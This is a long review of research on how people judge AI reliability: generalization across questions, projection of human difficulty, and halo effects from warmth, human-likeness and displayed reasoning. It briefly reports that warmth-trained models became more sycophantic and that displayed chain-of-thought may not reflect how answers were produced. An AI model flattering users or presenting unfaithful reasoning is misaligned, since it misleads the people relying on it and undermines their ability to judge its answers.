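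Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalize from one of a model's answers to another. They call the rule that people follow the human generalization function, and write it as

b(x | x′, f)

Here f is the model, x′ is a question that a person has seen it answer, x is a different question, and b is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer x correctly. Suppose a woman thinks a chatbot has a 0.60 chance of answering a question about inheritance tax correctly. If she sees it solve a physics problem and raises her estimate to 0.65, her belief has changed by 0.05. If her estimate stays at 0.60, she has not generalized from physics to tax.

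Vafa and colleagues took 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. Most tasks were exam-style questions on subjects such as mathematics, literature and law, and the rest were puzzles meant to be hard for language models. Online participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments.

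In a pilot survey that paired questions at random, most pairs produced no change in belief. This is good evidence against an unlimited halo, in which any success would make a model seem better at everything. (After the pilot, the researchers deliberately chose pairs that were likely to change beliefs, so the full set of judgments can't show how common such changes are.)

The result doesn't rule out a weak halo, because participants saw only one answer before revising each estimate. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, each extra correct answer raised expectations for the next task by less than 1 point, and few people would bother to revise an estimate by so little.

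The changes in belief were predictable. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs of questions would change people's beliefs. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, BERT could tell them apart 81% of the time. A simpler method that used only whether the model had answered x′ correctly was right 60% of the time, and one that also used whether both questions came from the same task was right 69% of the time. People therefore paid attention to more than the general subject. For example, BERT predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would probably change beliefs about a question on metabolism, but that a correct answer about a TV sitcom would not affect beliefs about arithmetic.

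Wrong answers also seemed to change beliefs more often than correct ones. For random pairs, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that a wrong answer would change someone's belief, compared with 32% for a correct answer. Both figures may be too high, because BERT was trained on pairs chosen to change beliefs, but the difference fits the experiments in which children's distrust spread more readily than their trust. The effect of an answer also depended on the question's difficulty. A correct answer to a basic question about colours made little difference to beliefs about advanced chemistry, while a wrong answer to the same question was more likely to change them.

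### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues give an example of two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model 1 can do nothing else. Model 2 can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user correctly concludes that Model 1 is good only for arithmetic. She then sees Model 2 do multivariable calculus, assumes that it can do all three subjects, and gives it the same number of questions on each.

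| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Right | Right |
| Single-variable calculus | Wrong | Wrong |
| Multivariable calculus | Wrong | Right |
| What the user gives it | Arithmetic | All three, in equal shares |
| Share of its answers that are right | 100% | 67% |

Model 2 is at least as good as Model 1 on every question, but a smaller share of the answers it gives her are right. With 100 questions on each subject, Model 2 gives her 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, while Model 1 gives her 100 right answers and she has to find another way to answer the rest. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful to her. Model 2 is worse only if a wrong answer does more harm than that.

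Her loss comes from not knowing where Model 2 is weak. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) measures this kind of loss by comparing a user who relies on an AI for every task with one who knows in advance how reliable it is on each. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, a user who relies on Model 2 for everything gains nothing overall, while one who uses it for everything except single-variable calculus gains the full value of 200 right answers.

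Vafa and colleagues also prove that whenever one model is at least as good as another on every question, some pattern of use makes the weaker one perform better, unless one of them is always right or always wrong. The proof doesn't show that people actually use models this way.

To look for reversals in practice, they tested eight language models on 500 random pairs of questions and used BERT to estimate what people would believe about each model. They scored each case as

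yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the estimated belief that it will answer correctly, and α is the cost of a mistake compared with the gain from a correct answer. A model scores well if people expect its correct answers and doubt its wrong ones. The size of α also sets how confident a user should be before relying on the model, by the same rule as for the will: the belief must be at least α/(α+1). The table gives the scores of four of the models, adjusted to run from 0 to 1.

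| Model | User needs 50% confidence | User needs 90% confidence | User needs 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score when mistakes mattered little and the worst when they mattered a great deal. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. In one of their examples, Llama-2 (70B) answered an economics question correctly but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. People who had seen a model answer the economics question correctly became more confident that it would get the arithmetic right.

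The reversal in the scores is weak evidence for this conclusion because the gaps in the last column are tiny and the beliefs are BERT's estimates. The adjustment also removes much of GPT-4's advantage. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong, and hardly at all on how many it gets wrong. The scores imply that people would give both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions they got wrong, with GPT-4 one or two points higher.

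Suppose a weak model gets 60 of 100 questions wrong and a strong one gets 20 wrong, and people rely on each in proportion to these beliefs. The weak model would cause about 37 mistakes and the strong one about 12, even though the strong one would score lower. The results still suggest that people were no better at anticipating the stronger model's mistakes. All eight models are now long out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current ones.

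### Why difficult successes impress people

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, explain these inferences with a model that designers of school tests use. It gives each person a single level of ability, a, and each question a single level of difficulty, d. A common formula for the chance that the person answers correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

Suppose a strong student has an ability of 1 and a weak one has −1, while an easy question has a difficulty of −3 and a hard one has 1. A teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak. The table shows how one answer should change her estimate.

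| What the teacher sees | How likely if he is strong | How likely if he is weak | Chance that he is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question, right | 50.0% | 11.9% | 81% |
| Easy question, right | 98.2% | 88.1% | 53% |
| Hard question, wrong | 50.0% | 88.1% | 36% |
| Easy question, wrong | 1.8% | 11.9% | 13% |

A teacher learns the most about a student when the student gets a hard question right or an easy one wrong. This is true of students because they mostly find the same questions hard. They learn arithmetic before calculus and need it to do calculus, so a student who can integrate can nearly always add.

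Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people engage in "human projection," assuming that whatever is hard for people is also hard for AI. This leads to errors when different tasks are hard for the AI. For example, if a model correctly answers 80% of the questions people find easy and 80% of those they find hard, its success on a hard question is no better evidence of its ability than its success on an easy one.

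On 414 multiple-choice questions from an international mathematics test for schools, adults recruited online got 67% right on average, and the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023 got 82% right. ChatGPT got about a fifth of the questions wrong at every level of difficulty, as measured by how many adults had failed them. None of the people who took the test showed this pattern.

How hard a task is for people is sometimes a useful guide to how hard it will be for newer AI models, though a user may not know when. *SciPredict* (2026) found that models were better at predicting the results of scientific experiments when human experts had rated the questions easier. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) found that tasks involving false beliefs were harder than those involving true ones for both people and models. But on the visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers*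 (2026), people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved only 10.6%.

### Predicting ChatGPT's answers

Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on ten of the mathematics questions, and another 222 to predict the success of a randomly chosen person. On average, people expected ChatGPT to get 80% right, which was very close to its actual score. But they overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones, predicting about 90% on the easiest and 65% on the hardest.

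As difficulty rose, people's expectations of ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as their expectations of a person. This doesn't necessarily mean that they projected less, because the predictions about people from participants who were most optimistic about people's mathematics looked almost the same as the predictions about ChatGPT. Participants seemed to think of ChatGPT roughly as a person who is very good at mathematics.

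Participants then estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered one of the hardest questions correctly, saw its result on another question that was either very easy or very hard, and revised their estimate. The published regressions imply that success on a hard question raised the estimate by about 13 points more than success on an easy one, compared with 16 points for participants judging a person. Failure on an easy question lowered it by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one, compared with 11 points for a person. Participants were therefore nearly as impressed by ChatGPT's success on hard questions as by a person's, but they were more forgiving when it failed easy ones.

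Participants always had to predict the answer to a hard question, so success on another hard question may have raised their estimates only because the two were similar, as Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge. The experiment also can't show whether success on hard questions makes people overconfident about easy ones, which is the error in the calculus example.

### Dividing work between people and an AI

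A second experiment came closer to testing this error. Participants chose 60 times whether a person or an AI should answer a mathematics problem, and after each choice they saw whether the answer was right. The AI was right 66% of the time on both grade-school and high-school problems, while people were right 78% of the time on grade-school problems and 23% of the time on high-school problems. Participants then chose who should answer ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was to give the grade-school problems to people and the high-school problems to the AI.

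Someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI would see it beat people at the high-school problems and conclude that it had more ability, so it must also be better at the easier ones. She would therefore not settle on this split. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that such a person ends up using the AI for everything or for nothing, however much evidence she sees.

When the AI had a name and a human-like presentation, 34% of participants gave it both kinds of problem and 55% chose the best split. Those figures were 15% and 73% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Only 117 people took part in this version. In an earlier version with 309 people, the researchers also found that fewer gave both kinds of problem to the black box, but they did not find that more chose the best split. Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the problems by school level in the later version because they think the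 earlier participants had misjudged which problems people found hard.

Most participants in the later version divided the work correctly, so their projection was at most partial. Giving the AI every problem would also have lowered the score only slightly, to an average of 13.2 correct out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best split and 10.1 for people alone. The experiment doesn't show whether users would be more careful if mistakes on the easy problems mattered most.

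### A chatbot for parents

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested projection with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to an answer from a library of human-checked answers. It can misunderstand a question and give a good answer to a different one, which is useless to the parent who asked.

This experiment was about how human-like the mistakes were, not how difficult the questions were. One parent had asked which brand of car seat to buy. A person might mistakenly reply with where to install the seat, but a reply about brands of baby food would be much stranger. The researchers found five pairs of real conversations in which both replies were equally useless but parents rated one mistake as more reasonable.

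They then recruited 905 people in the United States who were parents or hoping to become parents. Everyone saw the same three useful replies, then two useless ones that were either the more reasonable or the less reasonable mistakes. Belief in Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after the less reasonable mistakes, and trust fell 75% further. When participants could choose a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles, 49% of those who had seen the more reasonable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen the less reasonable ones.

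The researchers also checked whether participants used Dewey in the next three weeks. Only 3.3% of the group that saw reasonable mistakes did (about 15 people), compared with 1.3% of the other group (about 6). Because these counts are so small, the difference in real use is much less certain than the difference in which link people chose.

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that Dewey's strange mistakes were misleading because most of its answers were very useful. But a parent who knows little about a chatbot may be right to treat a strange mistake as a warning if bad chatbots make more of them than good ones do. The experiment used only one chatbot, so it can't show whether that is the case. Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that projection is irrational. Users rarely know what an AI learned from, and they may learn about it faster by judging it as they would a person than by starting afresh with every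 task.

### A test in 2026

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether failures on easy tasks put people off more than failures on hard ones. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

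More failures lowered the bids, from an average of 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the failed diagrams had little effect on bids, which averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants' questionnaire ratings of AI's usefulness fell more after failures on easy diagrams, so difficulty may have changed their opinions of AI without much changing whether they paid to use the tool.

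Anthis and colleagues expected a larger effect. They suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of abilities if they can see clearly what it is. Calculators, for instance, are far better than people at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. People know this and rely on them without hesitation.

The test designers' formula suggests another explanation. When a person attempts a fixed set of questions, the formula estimates ability only from the number of correct answers, regardless of which questions they were. A tool that fails on the simplest diagrams has also succeeded on the most complex ones, so the unexpected failures and successes cancel out. The result is therefore compatible with projection. It may differ from the ChatGPT result because those participants saw only one answer, with nothing to offset it.

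### What examinations and mathematics results tell the public

People who follow AI in the news often see single striking results. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed an MBA course exam but could not count the r's in "strawberry". That mistake is several years old, but the contrast helps explain why passing an exam means less for a machine than for a person.

A law exam does not test whether candidates can count pages or copy a name correctly, because nearly all of them can, and such questions would not separate good candidates from bad ones. It is safe to assume that a person who passes has these basic skills, but an AI's passing score is much weaker evidence of them than of its ability to answer questions like those on the exam.

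Examiners also supply the relevant facts. A question about wills might say that a woman's sister is a witness to her will and also inherits her house, and ask what follows. A woman who writes her own will with a chatbot may never mention that the sister inheriting her house is also a witness. A good lawyer would ask, since in some countries a witness can lose her inheritance. A chatbot could know this rule well enough to pass the exam and still not ask.

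An AI's rank against human contestants calls for the same caution. An AI that beats 99% of the people in a mathematics contest is better than they are at those problems, but it may not have the other abilities that people who do so well usually have.

The survey by Vafa and colleagues suggests that the public may not infer much about an AI's ability in unrelated subjects from its performance in mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux summarize it as showing that people generalize from mathematics to physics but not to literature. However, the participants saw answers to single questions. A headline that calls an AI a genius could have a broader effect, as the word "smart" did among kindergarteners, though neither experiment tested headlines.

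People can also conclude too much from a silly mistake. A chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word may still answer questions about wills correctly, and someone who gives up on it because of the miscount could miss good advice, as some parents may have done with Dewey.

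## Do a friendly manner and visible reasoning make an AI seem more accurate?

People often have to judge an AI's answer before they know whether it is right. A woman who asks a chatbot about her will can't check the law, but she can see that the reply is friendly, well written and full of reasons. These qualities don't show that the legal advice is correct. If they make her think it is, that is a halo effect, like the one that made a warm lecturer seem a better teacher.

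A friendly manner can make people more likely to follow an AI's advice without making them think it is more accurate. They may feel awkward about refusing, or find it easier to admit a mistake to a friendly AI. To demonstrate a halo effect, an experiment has to vary the AI's manner at random and find that this changes how accurate people think its advice is. If it finds only that people follow more of the advice, it has shown that friendliness makes the AI more persuasive.

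### An assistant that shows understanding

In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026) asked 462 working adults six questions about which of two countries had the larger population. After each answer, an AI assistant recommended the other country, and participants could change their answers.

About half of the participants got a friendly version of the recommendation. If someone chose Colombia over Germany, the assistant replied that it could see why they had, called the choice understandable, and recommended Germany "taking your perspective into account". The neutral version recorded the choice, repeated that the question was about total population, and recommended Germany. The table shows how often participants switched to the assistant's answer.

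| | Neutral version | Friendly version | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant right at first, advice wrong | 24.2% | 32.3% | 1.51 |
| Participant wrong at first, advice right | 26.3% | 39.4% | 1.80 |

An odds ratio of 1.51 means the friendly version made the odds of switching about one and a half times as high. Both increases are very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between the two ratios could easily be due to chance (p = .29), so there is no good evidence that friendliness increased switching more for good advice than for bad.

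The design could not have settled that question anyway. The assistant always recommended the option the participant had not chosen, so its advice was right exactly when the participant was wrong. People who chose the wrong country may have known less and so been easier to persuade, whatever the quality of the advice.

This rule also meant that the assistant's advice was right only 36% of the time, because participants' first answers were right 64% of the time. If both groups started equally accurate, the switching rates imply that each ended with about 58% of its answers right. Friendliness therefore led to more corrections and more new mistakes, which roughly cancelled out. With a more accurate assistant, the same extra switching would have improved people's answers.

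The friendly message sounded warmer than the neutral one, but it also acknowledged the participant's view, reassured them, referred to their choice more personally and was slightly longer. The reassurance alone could have produced the effect without any halo, since people may give up an answer more readily after hearing that it was understandable. The neutral message was also rather stiff and may have put some people off.

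Participants who thought the assistant was more socially intelligent also tended to think it was more reliable and to give its opinions more weight. But they answered these questions after all six trials, so following the advice may have shaped their opinion of the assistant. Part of the link may also come from some participants tending to give high or low ratings on every question. Mizrak and colleagues estimated whether the friendly message led participants to follow wrong advice by changing perceived social intelligence and, in turn, the other ratings, but the result could be due to chance (p = .09).

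A more direct test of the halo would compare how accurate the two groups thought the assistant was. The article's main results compare how socially intelligent and understanding each group found the assistant, and how often each group switched. These results are good evidence that the friendly package persuades people, but only suggestive evidence that it makes an AI seem more accurate. Mizrak and colleagues call the halo a proposed pattern and do not claim to have shown that it caused the switching.

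### Warmth, competence and human-likeness

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately, instructing it to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of each. Fifty-eight people talked to it about biology, history, healthy living or relationships. Raising competence from minimal to maximal increased trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth increased it by 0.6 points.

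The comparison between warmth and competence depends on how strong the instructions for each were. A minimally competent chatbot gives poor answers, so participants had good reason to trust it less. Warmth did not make up for incompetence, and it added about the same amount of trust whether the chatbot was competent or not. Almost all of that gain came from raising warmth from minimal to medium, so users may mainly be reacting against a cold manner, as in the horn effect.

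Another 57 people talked to chatbots that showed different kinds of empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot seemed to grasp what the user was thinking or feeling, but not when it seemed to share the feeling. This fits the result from Mizrak and colleagues, whose friendly assistant claimed to understand people's choices. It also fits an experiment with 410 people by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), which Mizrak and colleagues describe. In that experiment, people were more likely to take a language model's advice if they attributed more intelligence to it, but not if they attributed more feelings to it.

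People therefore seem to distinguish kindness from intelligence in a machine, at least partly. Showing understanding may raise trust because it looks like intelligence. It may even be weak evidence of intelligence, since a system that can work out why someone made a mistake has some grasp of the problem. The scripted assistant in the population experiment had no such grasp and would have called any choice understandable.

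Designers can also make an AI seem human by giving it a name, a face or a chatty style. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested several such designs of an AI financial adviser on 1,256 people. Participants who found the adviser more human-like had more trust in its abilities and more emotional trust in it, which led them to see less risk in following its advice.

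The pattern depended on how much participants knew about finance. Those who knew little tended to trust the adviser's abilities more when they found it human-like, and so perceived less risk, while those who knew a lot tended to perceive more risk when they found it human-like. If human-likeness causes these differences, it reassures the people least able to check the advice.

Trust in an adviser's abilities is close to a belief about its accuracy, so this result looks more like a halo effect than extra switching does. However, the analysis used each person's rating of how human-like the adviser was, not which design they had seen. Someone already impressed by the advice may have rated the adviser as both more human and more capable. So although the experiment varied the design, the link between human-likeness and trust is mostly a correlation.

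### Does showing the reasoning help?

Many AI models generate intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This tends to improve the answer, and some products show the text to users in full or as a summary. The text does not always match the process that produced the answer, so users who read it as a record of that process may be mistaken.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that displayed reasoning makes a system look like a thinking person who could take over a decision. In their view, people defer to the system only if they also believe it knows more than they do. The paper draws on other researchers' studies and has no new data.

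Lack and colleagues also warn against carrying trust from one task to another without justification, which they call a "fallacy of composition". For example, a doctor who knows that a model detects pneumonia well on chest scans might trust it to detect rarer diseases too. They suggest that seeing the model as human-like could encourage this error, because people's skills often rest on general abilities. If so, displayed reasoning might help trust spread between domains. The experiments on displayed reasoning below don't test this, because each measures trust within one kind of task.

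In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers. For each candidate, participants made a decision alone, saw an AI's recommendation and decided again. In the first 20 rounds, they and the AI had the same two facts about each candidate. In the next 20, participants also had a personality score that they knew the AI did not have.

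When people had the same facts as the AI, they agreed with it 88.7% of the time if they saw no reasoning and 90.7% if they saw extensive reasoning. When they knew something the AI didn't, they agreed 77.3% of the time without reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Brief reasoning had almost the same effect as extensive reasoning.

The personality score improved people's accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning and 15.0 points with extensive reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led people to use their own knowledge less. Part of the gap may be harmless, because reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first 20 rounds, when the AI was the better judge. Chen and colleagues also measured agreement, which shows greater persuasion but not necessarily a halo effect, because people can be persuaded by an argument without thinking more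 highly of whoever makes it.

Other results are less consistent. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, and made them less likely to ask a follow-up question. But in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), neither of two kinds of explanation changed how confident people were in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the AI.

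### Can people tell good reasoning from bad?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether reasoning helps people who can't easily solve a problem themselves. They showed 125 high-school graduates an AI's answers, half of them wrong, to science and mathematics questions from a very hard engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw the answers in one of five forms.

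| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, seeing an AI's full reasoning raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. They distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw arguments on both sides. This result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that full reasoning, like one-sided arguments, persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. With only 25 people in each group, even the larger differences are uncertain.

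The ratings of helpfulness give a better reason for concern. Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the AI got there, and 36% when they said it had not. The published rates imply that about 55% of the answers were right in the first case and 44% in the second. Reasoning that seemed helpful was therefore slightly better evidence at most, but people treated it as much better. (They rated its helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.)

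The effect of visible reasoning depends largely on whether users notice mistakes in it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who spotted an error in a model's reasoning trusted it much less, while people who missed the error trusted it about as much as when the reasoning had no flaws. A lawyer might notice that a chatbot's reasoning about a will relies on the wrong country's law, while someone without legal knowledge might take the same reasoning as proof that the chatbot had been thorough.

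### Length, fluency and other cues

The clearest halo effect comes from the length of explanations. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied how long a model's explanations were and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answers were right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Longer explanations can sometimes help people detect errors, though. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), an experiment with an earlier question-answering system, longer written explanations helped more than short ones, but longer spoken explanations made people worse at detecting errors. Extra detail seems to help when it contains something users can check and have time to take in.

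People may not notice how an explanation affects them, and the measured effect on trust depends on how researchers ask. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people who ranked several responses side by side trusted those with an explanation more, even if the explanation was fake. When people rated each response separately, the advantage disappeared and average trust was close to 4 out of 5 for all of them. Chatbot users normally see one response at a time, so the rankings probably exaggerate the effect in ordinary use.

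Fluency is harder to assess, because none of these experiments varied it while keeping the content the same. It might mislead people because, until recently, only people could write fluently on a difficult subject, and they had usually studied it, whereas language models can do so even when they are wrong. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that Descartes regarded the ability to use words appropriately in endlessly varied situations as the only reliable outward sign of thought.

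Expressions of doubt could be more useful. People were less confident in answers whose explanations began with "I am not sure" than in those that sounded certain. The phrase helps people judge an answer if the model uses it mostly when it is likely to be wrong, but misleads them if it is only a matter of style.

Warmth may even be a sign of lower reliability in some models. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that this training also made models more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Someone choosing between two chatbots would have no reason to expect better legal advice from the kinder one, and might have some reason to expect worse. This doesn't mean that a friendly answer is less accurate than a blunt one from the same model.

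## When does trust in AI fail to spread?

One AI system's success does not make people trust every system with every task. People still prefer humans to machines for some kinds of work, and a mistake by one algorithm can make them expect less of another.

These findings concern two kinds of transfer. Trust can spread between tasks within one system, as when a woman trusts a chatbot with her will because it corrected her grammar. It can also spread between systems, as when that experience leads her to trust a different company's AI to read her X-ray. She could easily trust the chatbot with her will but not trust the other AI, since the chatbot's skill with grammar is better evidence about the chatbot than about another company's product.

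### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

An admissions officer can forecast how well applicants will do by reading each application or by using a statistical formula based on past students' records. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) use this example to introduce algorithm aversion, the tendency to give advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. This is puzzling because algorithms have consistently forecast better than people in research going back to psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 review of 20 studies.

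Aversion to algorithms depends on whether people have seen them make mistakes. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) summarises evidence that people are indifferent between an algorithm and a human adviser when they don't know how well either performs. Once they see an adviser make mistakes, their reliance on it falls more if it is an algorithm.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference in several experiments on estimates and forecasts. People followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, even when predicting romantic attraction, where researchers had expected aversion. The two results are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues studied what happens after an algorithm makes mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers have often cited the Dietvorst paper as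 if it showed how much people use algorithms in general.

The appreciation of algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among experienced forecasters, who relied on algorithms less than lay people did and made less accurate forecasts as a result.

Algorithm appreciation could be a halo effect that comes from vague admiration for computers, or it could come from a sensible belief that computers are good with numbers. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), a workshop report that summarises the experiments, notes that people who scored higher on a mathematics test relied more on the algorithm's advice, which gives some support to the second explanation.

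Algorithm aversion also has limits. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) reduced it by telling people that an algorithm could learn. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* found that people used inaccurate advice less when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person, but this difference was largest at the start and tended to fade. A chatbot's mistakes may therefore reduce trust in it more in the first week than later.

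### Tasks that seem to need a person

People also trust algorithms less with tasks they see as subjective, as Castelo, Bos and Lehmann argued in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019). *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) attributes this to a belief that algorithms ignore individual circumstances. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024), a review of 120 articles, similarly suggests that people may consider AI more competent at technical or mathematical tasks and humans more competent at judging emotions. Romantic attraction doesn't fit this view well, because it is highly subjective. Perhaps asking for a numerical forecast made the task seem more objective.

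The woman may therefore prefer a lawyer to a chatbot for her will, however good the chatbot's grammar, but its grammar may still have increased her trust in it for legal work. Suppose she would trust a lawyer 90% and the chatbot 30%, and a year of good grammar raises the second figure to 40%. She still prefers the lawyer, although some trust has spread from grammar to law. A study that compares her trust in people and machines would find aversion but miss the 10-point increase. To detect it, a researcher would have to vary how well the chatbot did at grammar.

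Low trust doesn't always stop people from following advice either. In *Dissociated Responses to AI*, Aydin and Malle (2024) asked people about two difficult legal cases, one on parole and one on an insanity plea. Participants gave their own view and then read an argument from either a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor". In the first experiment, with 196 people, the arguments moved participants' views by about 5 to 9 points on a 100-point scale, with little difference between the two advisors. Yet participants approved of the AI less, by 10 points in the insanity case and 8 in the parole case, though the 8-point gap could be due to chance.

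A second experiment, with 211 people, also measured two kinds of trust. Trust in the adviser's performance was only slightly lower for the AI than for the human (3.14 vs. 3.47), but moral trust, which concerns qualities such as sincerity and benevolence, was much lower (2.54 vs. 3.48). People can apparently consider an AI competent at law without considering it ethical.

### What has changed now that AI is familiar?

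Recent studies still find large differences in trust between tasks. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* (Alasmari, Alruwaili and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 335 people in March 2025. About 71% were at least somewhat confident in AI's ability to recall information, and 68% in its ability to make simple decisions, such as recommending films. Only 47% were as confident about complex decisions, such as medical diagnoses and legal judgments. When the survey described a doctor using AI to choose a treatment, 57% trusted the doctor's judgment more than the AI's.

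The respondents came from university and social networks, so these percentages don't describe the public. The survey questions were about AI in general, and their examples of AI tools were voice assistants such as Siri, not the chatbots many people now use. People more familiar with AI tended to trust it more, but this could be because experience raises trust or because people who trust AI use it more.

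Some researchers now doubt that people start out averse to algorithms. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) note this dispute in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* and treat the choice to use an algorithm as a trade-off between control over a decision and a better outcome. That may help explain why the students in the OpenClaw study wanted to approve the agent's email before it went out.

### One algorithm's failure and another's reputation

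Longoni and colleagues tested how people generalize from one system's failure to another system in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people in total. Most of the studies were about government services, such as benefit payments. Participants read about a failure by one agency's algorithm or employee, then estimated how likely another algorithm or person, usually at a different agency, was to fail at similar work.

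In one study of 502 people, some read that a review in Michigan had found errors in most of the unemployment benefit calculations made by an algorithm. The others read the same about a person. Everyone also read that 35% to 40% of such calculations are inaccurate on average. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm in Arkansas was to make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), and the second group rated a person there. The average rating was 5.44 for the algorithm and 4.77 for the person, a moderate difference of 0.55 standard deviations. Longoni and colleagues call this greater tendency to generalize failure from one algorithm to another "algorithmic transference".

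The proposed explanation is that people think algorithms are all much the same. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing this kind of work at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people doing it. In a statistical analysis, perceived similarity accounted for about 70% of the difference in expected failure. Participants' scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge made no significant difference to the effect, and technology workers in another study showed it too.

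Participants rated similarity after predicting failure, so their predictions may have influenced the ratings. Two other studies are better evidence because they varied what participants read. The table shows the average expectation of failure in all three studies.

| What participants read | Another algorithm | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| Main study described above | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| Second study, nothing about differences between states | 5.28 | 4.39 |
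| Second study, a note that states' algorithms (or staff) have little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |
| Third study, the second algorithm or person decides alone | 5.39 | 4.60 |
| Third study, an algorithm assists a person who makes the final decision | 4.30 | – |

In the second study, telling people that different contractors trained the states' algorithms almost closed the gap, and the remaining 0.19 points could be due to chance. The note about contractors should not have reassured participants if they simply thought algorithms were bad at calculating benefits. However, the note also stated outright that the algorithms would be hard to group together, so some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

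The result for human oversight is harder to interpret. Participants may have expected the person overseeing the algorithm to catch its mistakes, so they could have expected fewer wrong decisions even if they thought the algorithm was as bad as the first one.

None of these comparisons included people who hadn't read about a failure. The studies therefore show that people expected more failure from the second algorithm than from the second person, but not how much reading about the first failure changed those expectations.

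Greater transfer between algorithms isn't necessarily a mistake either. Two agencies that buy the same software will probably get the same errors, while two clerks rarely make identical ones. Longoni and colleagues argue that US agencies' systems are unlikely to be similar, because different contractors build some and the agencies' own staff build others. Many chatbot products, however, use the same underlying model and could share its faults.

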